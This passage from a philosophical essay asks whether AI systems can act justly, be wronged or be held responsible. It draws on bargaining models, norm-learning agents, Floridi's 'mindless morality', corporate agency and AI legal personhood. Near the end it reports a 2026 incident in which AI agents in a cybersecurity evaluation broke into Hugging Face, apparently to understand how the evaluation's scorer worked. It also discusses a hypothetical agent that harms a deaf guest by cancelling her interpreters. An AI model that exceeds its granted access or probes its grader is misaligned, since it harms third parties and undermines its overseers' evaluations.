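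| Corporation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, through its members | Disputed |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

The engine and the guard can be punished in the game theorist's sense whenever a loss they can foresee changes what they do. If thieves always ambush the guard at the front door, its planner can learn to use the back door, provided that the designer has made it count ambushes as losses. That is enough for the minimal view if "punishment" means only a foreseeable loss that changes behavior, but not for anyone who wants the guard to understand why it lost.

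Punishment can achieve some of its aims even when the offender feels nothing, as with a corporation. A fine can make an airline ground tired pilots, and its directors can understand what the court is condemning. But passengers who had no part in the offence may bear the cost through higher fares.

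## Can the system act justly or be treated unjustly?

Justice can concern how things turn out, why someone acts, or who has a claim. When passengers bear the cost of an airline's fine, the result is unfair to them even if the court acted justly. When a father cuts a cake in half for his two daughters, the equal halves are a fair outcome. He acts from a sense of justice if he cuts the cake equally because neither girl has a better claim, and he owes this to the girls. A slicing machine could produce the same halves, but it would not understand why they were fair, and it would have no claim to a share itself.

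### Dividing a cake

Game theorists have studied fair outcomes with players that don't need to understand anything. Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* starts with two people who are equally entitled to a chocolate cake. Each writes down the share she wants and hands it to a referee. If the two shares add up to more than the whole, the referee eats the cake. Otherwise each person gets the share she wrote down.

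Almost everyone would claim half, but self-interest doesn't explain why. If you claim two thirds, my best claim is one third, and if I claim one third, yours is two thirds. Neither of us could gain by changing our claim alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of any two positive claims that add up to the whole cake, so rational players could settle on a very unequal split.

Skyrms therefore asks what would happen in a large population over many generations. Each player has a fixed demand and meets partners at random. Demands that win more cake become more common, either because the players who make them have more offspring or because others copy them. The players make no choices, so a lookup program with a one-entry table could take part.

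*Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice* (D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny, 1998) describes a version in which modest players demand one third, fair players one half and greedy players two thirds.

| | Against a modest player | Against a fair player | Against a greedy player |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest player gets | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A fair player gets | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| A greedy player gets | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

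Suppose half the population is greedy and half is modest:

- A modest player always gets 1/3.
- A greedy player gets 2/3 from the modest half and nothing from the greedy half, so it averages 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.
- A fair newcomer gets 1/2 from the modest half and nothing from the greedy half, so it averages 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

The greedy and modest players do equally well, so neither type becomes more common. Fair newcomers do worse than both and die out. The population therefore stays as it is, even though it wastes a third of its cake. Two greedy players who meet get nothing, and two modest players leave a third of the cake to the referee.

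Other starting points lead to equal division. Fair players do better than modest ones when less than a third of the population is greedy, and better than greedy ones when there is more than one fair player for every three modest players. If the three types start out equally common, the modest and fair players average 1/3 each and the greedy players average 2/9. The next generation is then 37.5% modest, 37.5% fair and 25% greedy. Fair players now average 0.375, compared with 0.333 for modest players and 0.25 for greedy ones, and the fair players go on to take over the population.

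Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, measured how often this happens. They replaced the cake with ten dimes and ran the model 100,000 times from random starting mixtures. In 62,209 runs, everyone ended up demanding five dimes. In 27,469 runs, the population got stuck with some players demanding four and others six. The rest ended in more unequal mixtures. Players who occasionally try a different demand could free a stuck population, but it might take a very long time. In a population of 10,000 stuck at four and six, 1,334 of the players demanding six would have to switch to five at the same time.

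Fair division does much better if players tend to meet their own type. Suppose each player meets its own type 20% of the time and a random partner the other 80%. Greedy players then waste more meetings on each other, so a population without fair players settles at 62.5% modest and 37.5% greedy, where both types average 1/3. The first few fair players average (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625) × 1/2 = 0.35, which is more than 1/3, so their number grows. D'Arms and colleagues report that when players meet their own type this often, every starting mixture of the three types leads to equal division.

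Neighbourhoods can have a similar effect. Alexander and Skyrms put 10,000 players on a grid, where each played with its eight neighbours and then copied the most successful one if that neighbour had done better. Fair division won in more than 99.5% of runs, in about 16 generations on average. When each player got a new set of random "neighbours" every generation, it won in only about 70%. But if players can choose their partners, a greedy player would look for a modest one rather than another greedy one, as Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999) point out in *Models and Reality*. This probably makes it easier for a population to get stuck.

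### Stable but unfair

Equal division becomes less likely when players belong to recognisable groups. *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022) describes a model in which some players are "green" and the others "yellow", and they can demand 3, 5 or 7 of a resource worth 10. The colours mean nothing, but players can make different demands of each colour. Suppose greens have come to demand 7 from yellows, and yellows 3 from greens. A yellow who asks for 5 gets nothing, because 5 and 7 add up to more than 10. A green who asks for 5 gets 5 instead of 7. No one gains by changing their demand alone, so the arrangement lasts.

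O'Connor argues that groups often end up this way even if they start out equal in every respect, and that this helps explain why inequality between races and between the sexes is so widespread. So stability alone doesn't make a division just. Skyrms doesn't claim that it does, and writes in *Evolution and the social contract* (2007) that an evolutionary analysis doesn't tell us what to do and that existing social contracts are "not altogether admirable".

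The names of the strategies can also mislead. Game theorists use "spite" for harming yourself in order to harm someone else more. One strain of *E. coli* is spiteful in this sense because it produces a poison that kills other strains, even though doing so reduces its own reproduction, but nobody thinks the bacteria are malicious. Similarly, "fair" in the cake model describes a demand, not the player's character.

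### Learning to enforce a rule

The players in these models never object when someone demands too much, but other researchers have built agents that do enforce rules. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, put agents that learn by trial and error into a simulated world where they gather berries. One kind of berry is poisonous, but the poison takes effect only later, so an agent can't easily tell what made it ill. If other agents punish anyone who eats these berries, the penalty comes sooner than the illness, and agents learn to avoid the berries more easily.

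The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. This "silly rule" made the agents learn faster and more reliably to punish violations and obey both taboos. They also did better overall in the middle stages of learning. Perhaps the extra taboo gave them more practice.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), every agent could see all the punishments in its group. Each agent had a component that learned to classify behaviour as approved or disapproved, and the designers gave the agents a motive to punish what the group punishes. Groups of these agents developed social norms.

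Agents can also learn rules without punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents pursued their own goals while watching experienced agents, inferred which rules would explain the experienced agents' behavior, and followed those rules. The rules persisted as new agents replaced old ones, and groups that started with no rules also came to share some. The experiments examined how agents learn what a rule requires, but not what would motivate them to follow it.

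### When is a pattern a norm?

Suppose everyone in an office has lunch at one o'clock and washes up their own mug. Nobody minds if Tom has lunch at two, but his colleagues think he has done something wrong if he leaves his dirty mug in the sink. Lunch at one is a habit, while washing up is a norm. H. L. A. Hart distinguished rules from habits in much the same way.

Kitcher (1999), in *Games Social Animals Play*, objects that the cake model may explain why people divide things equally, but not their concept of justice. A greedy player that appears in a fair population gets less cake and dies out, but nothing in the model gives the others a reason to resent it more than any other obstacle. Barrett and colleagues similarly object to equating a sense of justice with dispositions to behave in certain ways. They suggest that people might claim half simply because they think, "the other player is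 just like me, so he'll do what I do", which has nothing to do with ethics.

One reply is that human norms are also patterns of behaviour, combined with shared expectations. According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, a group has a social norm if enough of its members prefer to follow a rule as long as they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should. Tom's colleagues expect him to wash his mug, he knows this, and he would probably wash it if he thought about what they expected. According to the reply, these facts are enough to make leaving the mug wrong.

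Some of the learning agents come fairly close to having norms. Vinitsky's agents represent what their group disapproves of and act on it. The agents in the berry world even punish violations of a taboo that protects nobody from harm, so they treat a breach as more than a nuisance. If such agents also formed expectations about one another's approval, it would be hard to deny that they had norms, except by appealing to feelings such as resentment.

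But an agent can have norms without having a sense of justice. A group could enforce the rule that yellows get 3 as firmly as it enforced the taboo on harmless berries. An agent that disapproved only of what its group punished would help to punish any yellow who asked for half. Many people would do the same, but others have objected to rules that everyone around them enforced, even rules that benefited them. To object to the rule about yellows in this way, an agent has to recognise that a person's colour is no reason to give her less.

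### Fairness among language models

Language models have learned from many human arguments about fairness, so they might recognise such reasons. But if a model stops being fair when told to win, its fairness was more like a default setting than a commitment, and research on bargaining gives some grounds for this concern. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) summarises several studies, one of which found that fairness in bargaining comes from a model's initial training on text and is not guaranteed. Another found that models violate fairness more often when prompts push them to maximise their own reward, and that a third party enforcing norms only partly prevents this.

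*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people with two kinds of artificial trader in a game about exchanging chips. People offered one chip for each chip they requested, although a purely selfish player might have asked for more, and they later mentioned fairness and coordination as main aims. Some agents built on GPT-4o, a language model, gained as much from trading as people did. Agents that used Bayesian calculations instead of a language model gained the most, even though other players often rejected their offers. If unfair offers still bring gains after many rejections, rejecting them may not be enough to preserve the human norm of even trades.

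Another common test is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. People often reject low offers, apparently because they find them insulting. A program can learn to reject them without any indignation, because doing so can lead to better offers later. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes simple learning agents that arrive at fair offers when they consider both past experience and future rewards. The agents receiving the offers learn to hold out for better ones.

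This kind of firmness can still make the outcome fairer. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) models people and AI agents playing the ultimatum game. It took fewer AI agents to keep a population fair if they adapted their behaviour to enforce fairness than if they treated everyone fairly regardless. An agent can enforce fairness in this way without knowing why the offers should be fair.

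*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) sets up the game for language models. The responding model is told that another participant has received 100 tokens and offered it some of them, and it chooses "Accept" or "Reject". The experiment compares neutral agents, agents instructed to care about fairness, and agents that the researchers steer. This comparison can show how easily a model's choices change, but a test for a sense of justice would also have to vary the facts, as in the test of whether the conference agent would lie to a speaker.

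Suppose the organiser gives the agent £600 to help two speakers with their travel costs:

- If both speakers need a £400 flight, equal shares are fair.
- If one needs a £500 flight and the other a £100 train ticket, equal shares would leave one with £200 too little and the other with £200 to spare.
- If the agent learns only that one speaker is called Adams and the other Young, nothing should change.
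- If the organiser tells it to favour a friend who needs no help, it should at least point out that this is unfair to the other speaker.

A fair player from the cake model would demand equal shares in all four cases. But as Barrett and colleagues point out, most of us think that someone who needs a resource more, or did more to produce it, may deserve a larger share. An agent that handled these four cases and similar ones well would have much of what we mean by a sense of justice.

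People may already apply some of the same standards to language models as they apply to one another. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,658 participants in total. In the ultimatum game, participants did not find it more appropriate to reject a low offer from a language model than the same offer from a person. But the models were acting on behalf of people, so participants may have thought that the person behind the model owed fairness.

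### Who is owed justice?

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that justice is useful only in certain circumstances. If everyone had as much as they wanted, nobody would need rules about property, and after a shipwreck the survivors would grab whatever could save them. The rules are also useful only when people are neither perfectly generous nor completely ruthless, and when they are roughly equal in power, so that each has something to gain if the others show restraint.

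Hume illustrates the last condition with imaginary creatures that are rational but too weak to make us feel the effects of their resentment. He thinks we would owe them gentle treatment, but not justice. Kitcher's doubts about the cake model concern the same condition. He says that when our ancestors found food, one of them was usually strong enough to take it. He suggests that weaker animals gained a share by forming alliances, since two weak animals together can beat a stronger one.

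This may explain how rules of justice arose, but it is a bad test of who can suffer injustice. People who enslave a defenceless population treat it unjustly, even if it could never fight back. Hume's condition also has strange results for machines. Two copies of an AI agent could be identical except that one controls a power station. We would have a good reason to bargain with that one, but it is hard to see why it would have a better claim to justice than the other.

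In John Rawls's theory of justice, moral persons have two powers. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worthwhile in life. Rawls says that any being with the capacity for these powers is owed equal justice, but he leaves open whether that capacity is necessary. Infants qualify because they can develop the powers. He thinks we owe animals compassion, but that this falls outside his theory.

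The chess engine has neither power. It can't revise its goal of winning or ask whether chess is worthwhile. The conference agent might have some of the first power, but organising a conference on request doesn't require a view of what is worthwhile. Martin, who feels nothing, seems to have both powers. He understands what he owed Ruth, and he could decide that he cares less about promotion than he used to. If Rawls's condition is enough for him too, he can be a victim of injustice.

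### Cheating a chess engine

Suppose Nadia is playing a chess engine at home and losing. She opens the program's settings and removes the engine's queen. She has broken the rules to gain an advantage, so it makes sense to say that she cheated. In an online tournament, she would have wronged the other players, but at home there doesn't seem to be anyone for her to wrong. Whether she could have wronged the engine itself depends on what it takes to have a claim.

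If the engine has an interest in winning, Nadia set it back by cheating, but she would also have set it back by winning honestly. A human opponent could complain that he had relied on her to keep to the rules. The engine relies on them too, in the sense that it calculates only with legal moves. But if a programmer reversed the sign of its scores, it would play to lose, and Nadia would be helping it by taking its queen. A person's wishes can also turn a harm into a favour, as when someone wants a tattoo, but that person then has to live with the tattoo, whereas nothing about the engine's life goes better or worse when the sign changes.

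The engine's fair play doesn't by itself mean that Nadia owes it fair play in return. It plays fairly only because its program lists no illegal moves, and it gives up nothing by following the rules. Grudge, which cooperated until its partner defected, reciprocated in a more impressive way, and Planner still wouldn't have wronged it by defecting. Nor is reciprocity necessary for being owed fair treatment. A guardian who secretly spends an orphaned baby's inheritance cheats the baby, who has never done anything for him. He would do the same wrong to a severely disabled adult who could never return a favour.

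Both can feel pain and pleasure, and the engine can't. Sentience explains very well why the guardian's victims matter, but it is less clear that only sentient beings can suffer injustice. Suppose Martin's colleagues share a project bonus among everyone else who worked on it, leaving him out because he won't be upset. He did as much work as they did and had plans for the money. If he complains, "you won't feel bad about it" is a poor answer, because his complaint is about his share. Someone who thinks nothing can be good or bad for a being without feelings will still say there is no victim.

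Interests seem to matter most, provided that having an interest means more than having a goal. A victim of injustice must have something at stake for itself. Feeling is the clearest way to have something at stake, and Martin's case suggests that having lasting plans of one's own may be another. Reciprocity matters more to which rules people can sustain than to who can be wronged. The engine has no feelings and no plans beyond the game, so Nadia can cheat against it without wronging it.

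The conference agent is currently in a similar position. A guest who tricks it into giving him a free ticket cheats the organiser, who loses the money. If he tricked a human cashier, he would also wrong her by using her to cheat her employer. To say the same about the agent, we would need reason to think it had something of its own to lose.

### The six systems

| System | Can it take part in a fair pattern? | Does it act from a sense of justice? | Can others treat it unjustly? |
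|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup program | Yes | No | No |
| Chess engine | Yes, within the game | No | No |
| Game character | Yes, within the game | No | No |
| AI agent built on a language model | Yes | Not clearly | No good case at present |
| Corporation | Yes | Yes, through its members | Yes, at least through its members |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes, though not always | Yes |

The minimal view requires more than is necessary for fair patterns, since a lookup program that always demands half can take part in one without having any goals. But it requires too little for the other two kinds of justice. The guard has goals and makes choices, but he would divide stolen coins however his designer specified, and he would have no complaint if another guard kept them all.

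## What follows for the treatment of AI systems

Suppose the agent organising the conference finds that the event is £800 over budget. It cancels the sign-language interpreters, and Amira, who is deaf, travels four hours to a day of talks she can't follow. She wants to know who wronged her and who will pay for her train ticket. The answers depend on how people treat the agent, which they could do in four main ways.

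| Treatment | Who answers to Amira | What the system must have | What goes wrong if the judgement is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | The people and companies behind it | Nothing | If the agent knew better, a wrongdoer escapes blame, and people may take the blame for something they couldn't foresee. |
| A moral agent that is accountable but not responsible | People, although the agent counts as the source of the harm | The ability to react, change and learn, but no beliefs, goals or moral understanding | If it was only a tool, its makers gain an excuse. If it understood what it did, people repair something they should have reasoned with. |
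| A responsible agent | The agent, perhaps along with people | Beliefs and goals, choice, a response to moral reasons and, on some views, consciousness | Blame falls on something that can't take it in, and Amira gets an empty apology. |
| A legal person without moral standing | The agent, out of its own assets | Assets and a fixed identity, plus lasting goals if the law is to deter it | If the assets are too small, Amira goes unpaid. If the agent can suffer, its owners can still wind it up like a company. |

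### A tool and the people behind it

When a ladder breaks, the injured person asks who made it, who sold it and whether anybody misused it. Treating the conference agent as a tool means asking the same questions about its developer and the organiser who used it.

Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

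A tool can still matter morally. Brey uses "moral factor" for any part of a larger arrangement that has moral implications, and offers the term as an alternative to calling artefacts moral agents. A speed bump outside a school is a moral factor because it slows drivers down. Similarly, an engineer can ask how the agent's budget limit affects deaf guests without assuming that the agent wronged anyone.

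### When nobody could have known

Treating a system as a tool works well if somebody behind it could have foreseen the harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that this is often not so with machines that learn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, he thinks the responsibility gap grows as computers become more complex and people can do less to control them directly. His argument runs roughly as follows:

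1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use comes to follow rules that its makers didn't write and can't predict.
3. So neither its makers nor its users are responsible for some of what it does.

One reply is that using something unpredictable is itself a choice. A man who keeps a leopard in his garden can't predict which neighbour it will bite, but he knows it might bite one. How much blame he deserves depends on how big the risk was and how easily he could have reduced it.

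The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner turned this idea into a formula in 2018. To find out how blameworthy someone is for doing a when she could have done b, one calculates:

(probability of the harm given a − probability of the harm given b) × (N − extra cost of b) / N

If a made the harm no more likely than b would have, the first bracket counts as 0. If b would have cost no more than a, the extra cost also counts as 0. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger N is, the less the cost of b excuses her. Her degree of blameworthiness is the highest result among all the alternatives she had.

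This example uses invented numbers and sets N at £4,000. The organiser let the agent cancel bookings freely, which created a 10% chance that a deaf guest would have no interpreter.

| What the organiser could have done instead | Chance of the harm | Extra cost | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each cancellation herself | 2% | £200 | 0.08 × 3,800 / 4,000 = 0.076 |
| Make every booking herself | 1% | £2,000 | 0.09 × 2,000 / 4,000 = 0.045 |

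She is therefore blameworthy to degree 0.076 for not checking the cancellations. Making every booking herself would have been slightly safer, but she has a better excuse for not doing that because of the expense.

The same calculation works for the agent. It had read that one guest needed interpreters, so cancelling them made the harm 90% likely. Keeping them would have cost £800 and left a 5% chance that the interpreters wouldn't turn up. The result is 0.85 × 3,200 / 4,000 = 0.68.

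The organiser's figure stays at 0.076 whatever the agent's is, because the two are not shares of a fixed total. She therefore gains nothing by saying that the agent made the decision.

Her figure depends on what she could have known. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the calculation to use the probabilities a person ought to have had, even if she never thought about the risk. Suppose the developer had warned her that agents that are over budget cancel such services 40% of the time. Her figure would then be 0.38 × 0.95 = 0.361, almost five times as high. So a responsibility gap that arises when a machine surprises everyone should shrink once people know what it can do.

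However, the formula doesn't test whether something is fit to be blamed at all. It would give 0.68 to any program with the same options and estimates, even one for which "deaf guest without interpreter" was only a label with a number attached. The agent's score is meaningful only if the agent can recognise moral reasons.

Some harms will still occur that no careful person would have foreseen. Coeckelbergh would blame the users and designers unless they could show that they were not responsible. This is sensible, because they have the records and Amira doesn't. Some of them will succeed, and an insurer could then pay for her ticket without blaming anyone, but that wouldn't satisfy people who want somebody punished.

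### Morality without a mind

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) offers another way to describe such cases. Under its theory of "mindless morality", the agent can be the moral source of what happened to Amira without having free will, mental states or responsibility.

The theory depends on levels of abstraction, which are the sets of features that an observer chooses to take into account. A cook can correctly treat a tomato as a vegetable even though a botanist classifies it as a berry. Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, argues that a thing is an agent only at some level of abstraction. If an observer records only whether a thing affects its surroundings, an earthquake is as much an agent as a person. Floridi therefore adds the three criteria from his work with Sanders: interactivity (the system and its surroundings act on each other), autonomy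 (it can change its state without an outside prompt) and adaptability (its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state).

An observer watching through a video camera for 30 seconds would find that a rock meets none of these criteria, a pendulum is only autonomous, a postbox is only interactive, and a person meets all three.

Floridi's main example is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the computer scientist Donald Michie described in 1961. It has 304 matchboxes, one for each position it can face, and the coloured beads inside them stand for moves. To make a move, the operator takes a bead at random from the right box. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads it used. After a draw, the operator replaces each of these beads with two, and after a win, with four.

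Suppose a box holds two beads for the centre square and two for a corner, so the chance of playing the centre is 50%. If Menace plays the centre and wins, the box then holds five centre beads and two corner beads, and the chance rises to 71%. If it loses, the chance falls to 33%.

Whether Menace is an agent depends on what the observer can see:

- Someone who sees a single game can't tell that Menace learns, so at this level it is not an agent.
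- Someone who sees a whole tournament notices its play improving. At this level it is adaptable as well as interactive and autonomous, so it is an agent.
- Someone who can also see the beads and the instructions finds that the rule never changes. The operator always draws at random, and only the contents of the boxes vary. At this level Menace is not adaptable, so it is not an agent.

These criteria give very different results from the minimal view. Under these criteria, Menace can count as an agent, even though it is a lookup table that rewrites itself and never compares one move with another. A chess engine that searches but never learns does not count as an agent, although it has a goal and chooses between moves.

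For Floridi, an agent is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. He understands evil as the destruction or impoverishment of anything that exists, but the rest of his theory would also work with ordinary harm. He imagines two carers in a hospital, H and W, who both respond to their patients, make their own decisions and learn from what works. H kills a patient and W cures one. One carer is a human and the other is a machine, but an observer who sees only this behaviour can't tell which is which. Floridi concludes that both are moral agents.

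He replies to the objection that machines have no goals by saying that they can behave in goal-directed ways. He doesn't require mental states, because they are hard to verify from outside. He thinks machines are free enough, because they could have acted differently if they had chosen differently.

Floridi takes the objection about responsibility most seriously. He agrees that it would be ridiculous to blame a machine, but argues that something can be a moral agent even if we can't blame it. Parents judge what small children do before the children are responsible for it. A search dog that finds a lost walker has done something good, even though it was a game to the dog. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, and Floridi considers him accountable for this but not responsible.

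An agent is "accountable" here if it is the source of a good or bad act, whether or not it can explain the act. Floridi makes accountability a necessary condition of responsibility. But he also says that the parents of an adult murderer may be responsible without being accountable, and he says much the same about engineers and their machines. Both claims can be true only if the parents are responsible for how they raised their son, and the engineers for how they built the machine. In that case, calling the conference agent accountable doesn't reduce its developer's responsibility.

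### Thresholds and sanctions

Floridi judges an agent good or bad by whether it stays within a limit that people set on something they choose to measure. He calls this limit the tolerance. An email filter, for instance, might be good if it misplaces no more than 1% of messages and bad if it misplaces more.

The arithmetic is easy, but choosing what to measure requires moral judgement. The three lost messages might include a hospital appointment, while the six might all be advertisements. If the conference agent had to keep 99% of its guests satisfied, it could leave a deaf guest without interpreters at every conference of 500 people and still meet that target.

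Floridi compares three sanctions for an agent that does wrong to the ways in which people censure one another:

| Sanction for an artificial agent | Human counterpart |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and modification | Mild social censure |
| Removal to a disconnected part of the network | Isolation |
| Deletion without a backup | Capital punishment |

He points out that antivirus programs already offer similar options, since they can repair, quarantine or delete an infected file. But he says that re-engineering a machine is no more a punishment than building higher banks along a river that floods. His sanctions therefore repair or incapacitate machines rather than punish them, and the comparison with capital punishment overstates the significance of deletion.

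He suggests that artificial agents could follow a professional code too. The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics has sixteen rules for its members' conduct, such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy, and he thinks fifteen of them make sense for artificial agents. The doubtful one is the duty to improve public understanding of computing.

### Who chooses the level?

Floridi accepts that a program can be an agent for users who can't read its code but not for someone who can. If agency depends on what observers can see, a developer could turn its product into an accountable moral agent just by keeping the code secret. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, also object to making moral agency depend on the chosen level of abstraction.

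*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* considers moral agency and responsibility from the designer's level. If the agent follows a table it can't modify, the designer can see this, so the agent is not a moral agent and the designer is fully responsible. Even if the agent could rewrite the whole table, the designer would keep a strong moral responsibility for the agent.

Floridi replies that people choose a level for a purpose, and have to justify that purpose. This answers the case of the secretive developer, because if the purpose is to decide who should compensate Amira, the right level includes everything the developer could have seen. He also warns that if we stop treating something as a moral agent once we can see how it works, neuroscience might one day show that there are no moral agents. That is a good reply to anyone who excuses a machine only because its workings are visible, but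 it doesn't excuse the people who built it.

### Johnson, Stahl and Coeckelbergh

Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri also draw on the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who distinguishes action from mere behaviour. An action comes from mental states, in particular an intention to act. Johnson thinks such intentions arise from an agent's freedom, so she denies that computer systems have them. She still distinguishes computers from rocks, because computers have intentionality.

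Menace shows why the distinction matters, since nothing in the matchboxes intends to win. By Ward and colleagues' definition of intention, however, the chess engine does intend to win, and the conference agent may have intended to save £800. If Johnson insists that real intentions require freedom, her objection depends on what freedom is, and a machine could meet List's three conditions for it.

Stahl objects in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004) that computers process data but don't understand what the data mean. If a man pushes an old lady off the pavement into the road, he may be trying to kill her or to get her out of the path of a reckless skater, and any number of other facts could matter too. Stahl thinks that people can pick out the relevant facts because they take part in such situations, but that no algorithm can determine in advance which facts are relevant.

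He therefore expected computers to fail the Moral Turing Test, which Colin Allen and colleagues had proposed in 2000. In this test, a judge discusses morality with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart.

Stahl limited his argument to the computers of his time and did not rule out moral machines in principle. Language models have since made his argument much weaker, because they can ask about the skater without being told that skaters matter. In 2024, Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults moral judgements written by people and by GPT-4. Participants who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's judgements better on almost every measure. They could still identify the source more often than chance, perhaps because GPT-4's answers seemed too good.

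But Stahl noted that passing the test would reveal little about how a machine acts. He also allowed that there may be good reasons to hold computers responsible even if they are not moral agents. If those reasons are practical, they may support giving computers legal personhood better than they support blaming them.

Coeckelbergh doubts that mindless morality leaves humans out as completely as its proponents claim, since people invented the notion of a system and decide what belongs to one. This is true but does little to weaken the claim, because a concept need not be about the people who invented it, just as the periodic table isn't about chemists. His better objection is that people ordinarily hold someone responsible if they see him as a moral agent, while Floridi and Sanders ask them to see a moral agent without holding it responsible. Separating the two is useful to an investigator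 who has to find out which of several programs caused a harm and stop it. But Amira finds it strange to hear that the agent did something evil and that there is no point in reproaching it.

### What a corporation can answer for

Companies are the best evidence that something can be responsible without feeling anything. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge its options, and controls which one it chooses. These conditions resemble the earlier tests for choice and moral reasons, and they don't include consciousness.

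The Herald of Free Enterprise disaster shows why people may want to blame a company as well as its staff. In 1987 the ferry left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company. But a prosecution of the company for manslaughter failed because the law at the time required a sufficiently senior individual to be guilty too.

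A company can even reach a judgement that none of its directors shares. In an example adapted from List and Pettit, an airline must decide whether to replace a part in its planes. The directors agree that it should replace the part if the part is dangerous, a new one would be safer and the airline can afford it.

| | Is the part dangerous? | Would a new one be safer? | Can the airline afford it? | Replace the part? |
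|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every director opposes replacing the part, but each of the three questions gets a yes from a majority. If the board votes on the questions and follows the results, the airline will replace the part. The airline can then give its reasons to an inquiry, though no director accepts all of them.

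In a 2021 paper, List compared AI systems with companies. He tentatively concluded that, under certain conditions, AI systems could also be responsible agents and even have limited rights. He proposed that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, someone has taken on the liability, or both.

For now, an airline is much easier to hold responsible than the conference agent. The airline owns planes, keeps its identity for decades and has members who can be ashamed of what it did. The agent may have no money and no memory of last week. If people treat the agent as responsible too early, the organiser can forward an apology it wrote and do nothing more.

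### A person only in law

A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Companies are legal persons, and in 2017 New Zealand gave the same status to the Whanganui River. The river doesn't need to have beliefs or make choices to hold this status, so legal personhood doesn't require passing any of the earlier tests. However, fines would deter an AI agent only if it had lasting goals.

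In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo and colleagues argue that personhood is a bundle of rights and duties that societies confer to solve practical problems, rather than something to discover in a machine. They think societies can split the bundle up. For example, an AI agent that makes contracts might have to carry insurance and be open to lawsuits, without any right to vote or to continue existing. Courts could then sanction the agent without anyone first having to settle whether it is conscious. Courts already do something similar under maritime law when they seize a ship to settle a claim because its owner is out of reach.

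Leibo and colleagues also warn that designers can exploit people's social instincts by making a machine seem like a person. Another danger is that legal persons can protect the people behind them from liability. The owners of a limited company, for example, usually lose only what they put into it. If the developer set up the conference agent as a legal person with £50 in its account, Amira could win in court and still not get her fare back. So a law that made AI agents legal persons would need to require enough assets or insurance to cover the harm they might do.

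Legislators have mostly moved away from the idea of legal personhood for AI. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. By 2020, the Parliament had decided that AI systems did not need legal personality. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI.

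An Ohio bill from 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient, preventing them from marrying, owning property or running companies, and making their owners or users responsible for harm. Although a legislature can decide who may own property, it can't settle by a vote whether something has feelings. It doesn't need to, because owners can be liable for harm either way.

### Who answered in 2026

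In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

The investigators explained the agents' conduct by their aims, as detectives would explain a burglary. This was more informative than calling it a malfunction, because an agent that wants to understand a scorer will probably act differently next time from one that wants to steal answers. People who want to prevent another attack therefore need to know which aim the agents had.

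Afterwards, though, OpenAI had to answer for what happened. It contained the agents, published a report and paused some of its training, and the US senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the company. After the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, a company, not its software, likewise answered to the country's parliament.

In effect, people treated OpenAI's agents as the source of the harm and held the company responsible for it. This fits systems that have goals and make choices but have not clearly shown that they respond to moral reasons. The agents' aims also affect how much blame the company deserves. Now that developers know agents may do this, they should assign a higher probability to another such attack. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, a company that takes no precautions will therefore be more blameworthy next time.

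### What developers write about their models

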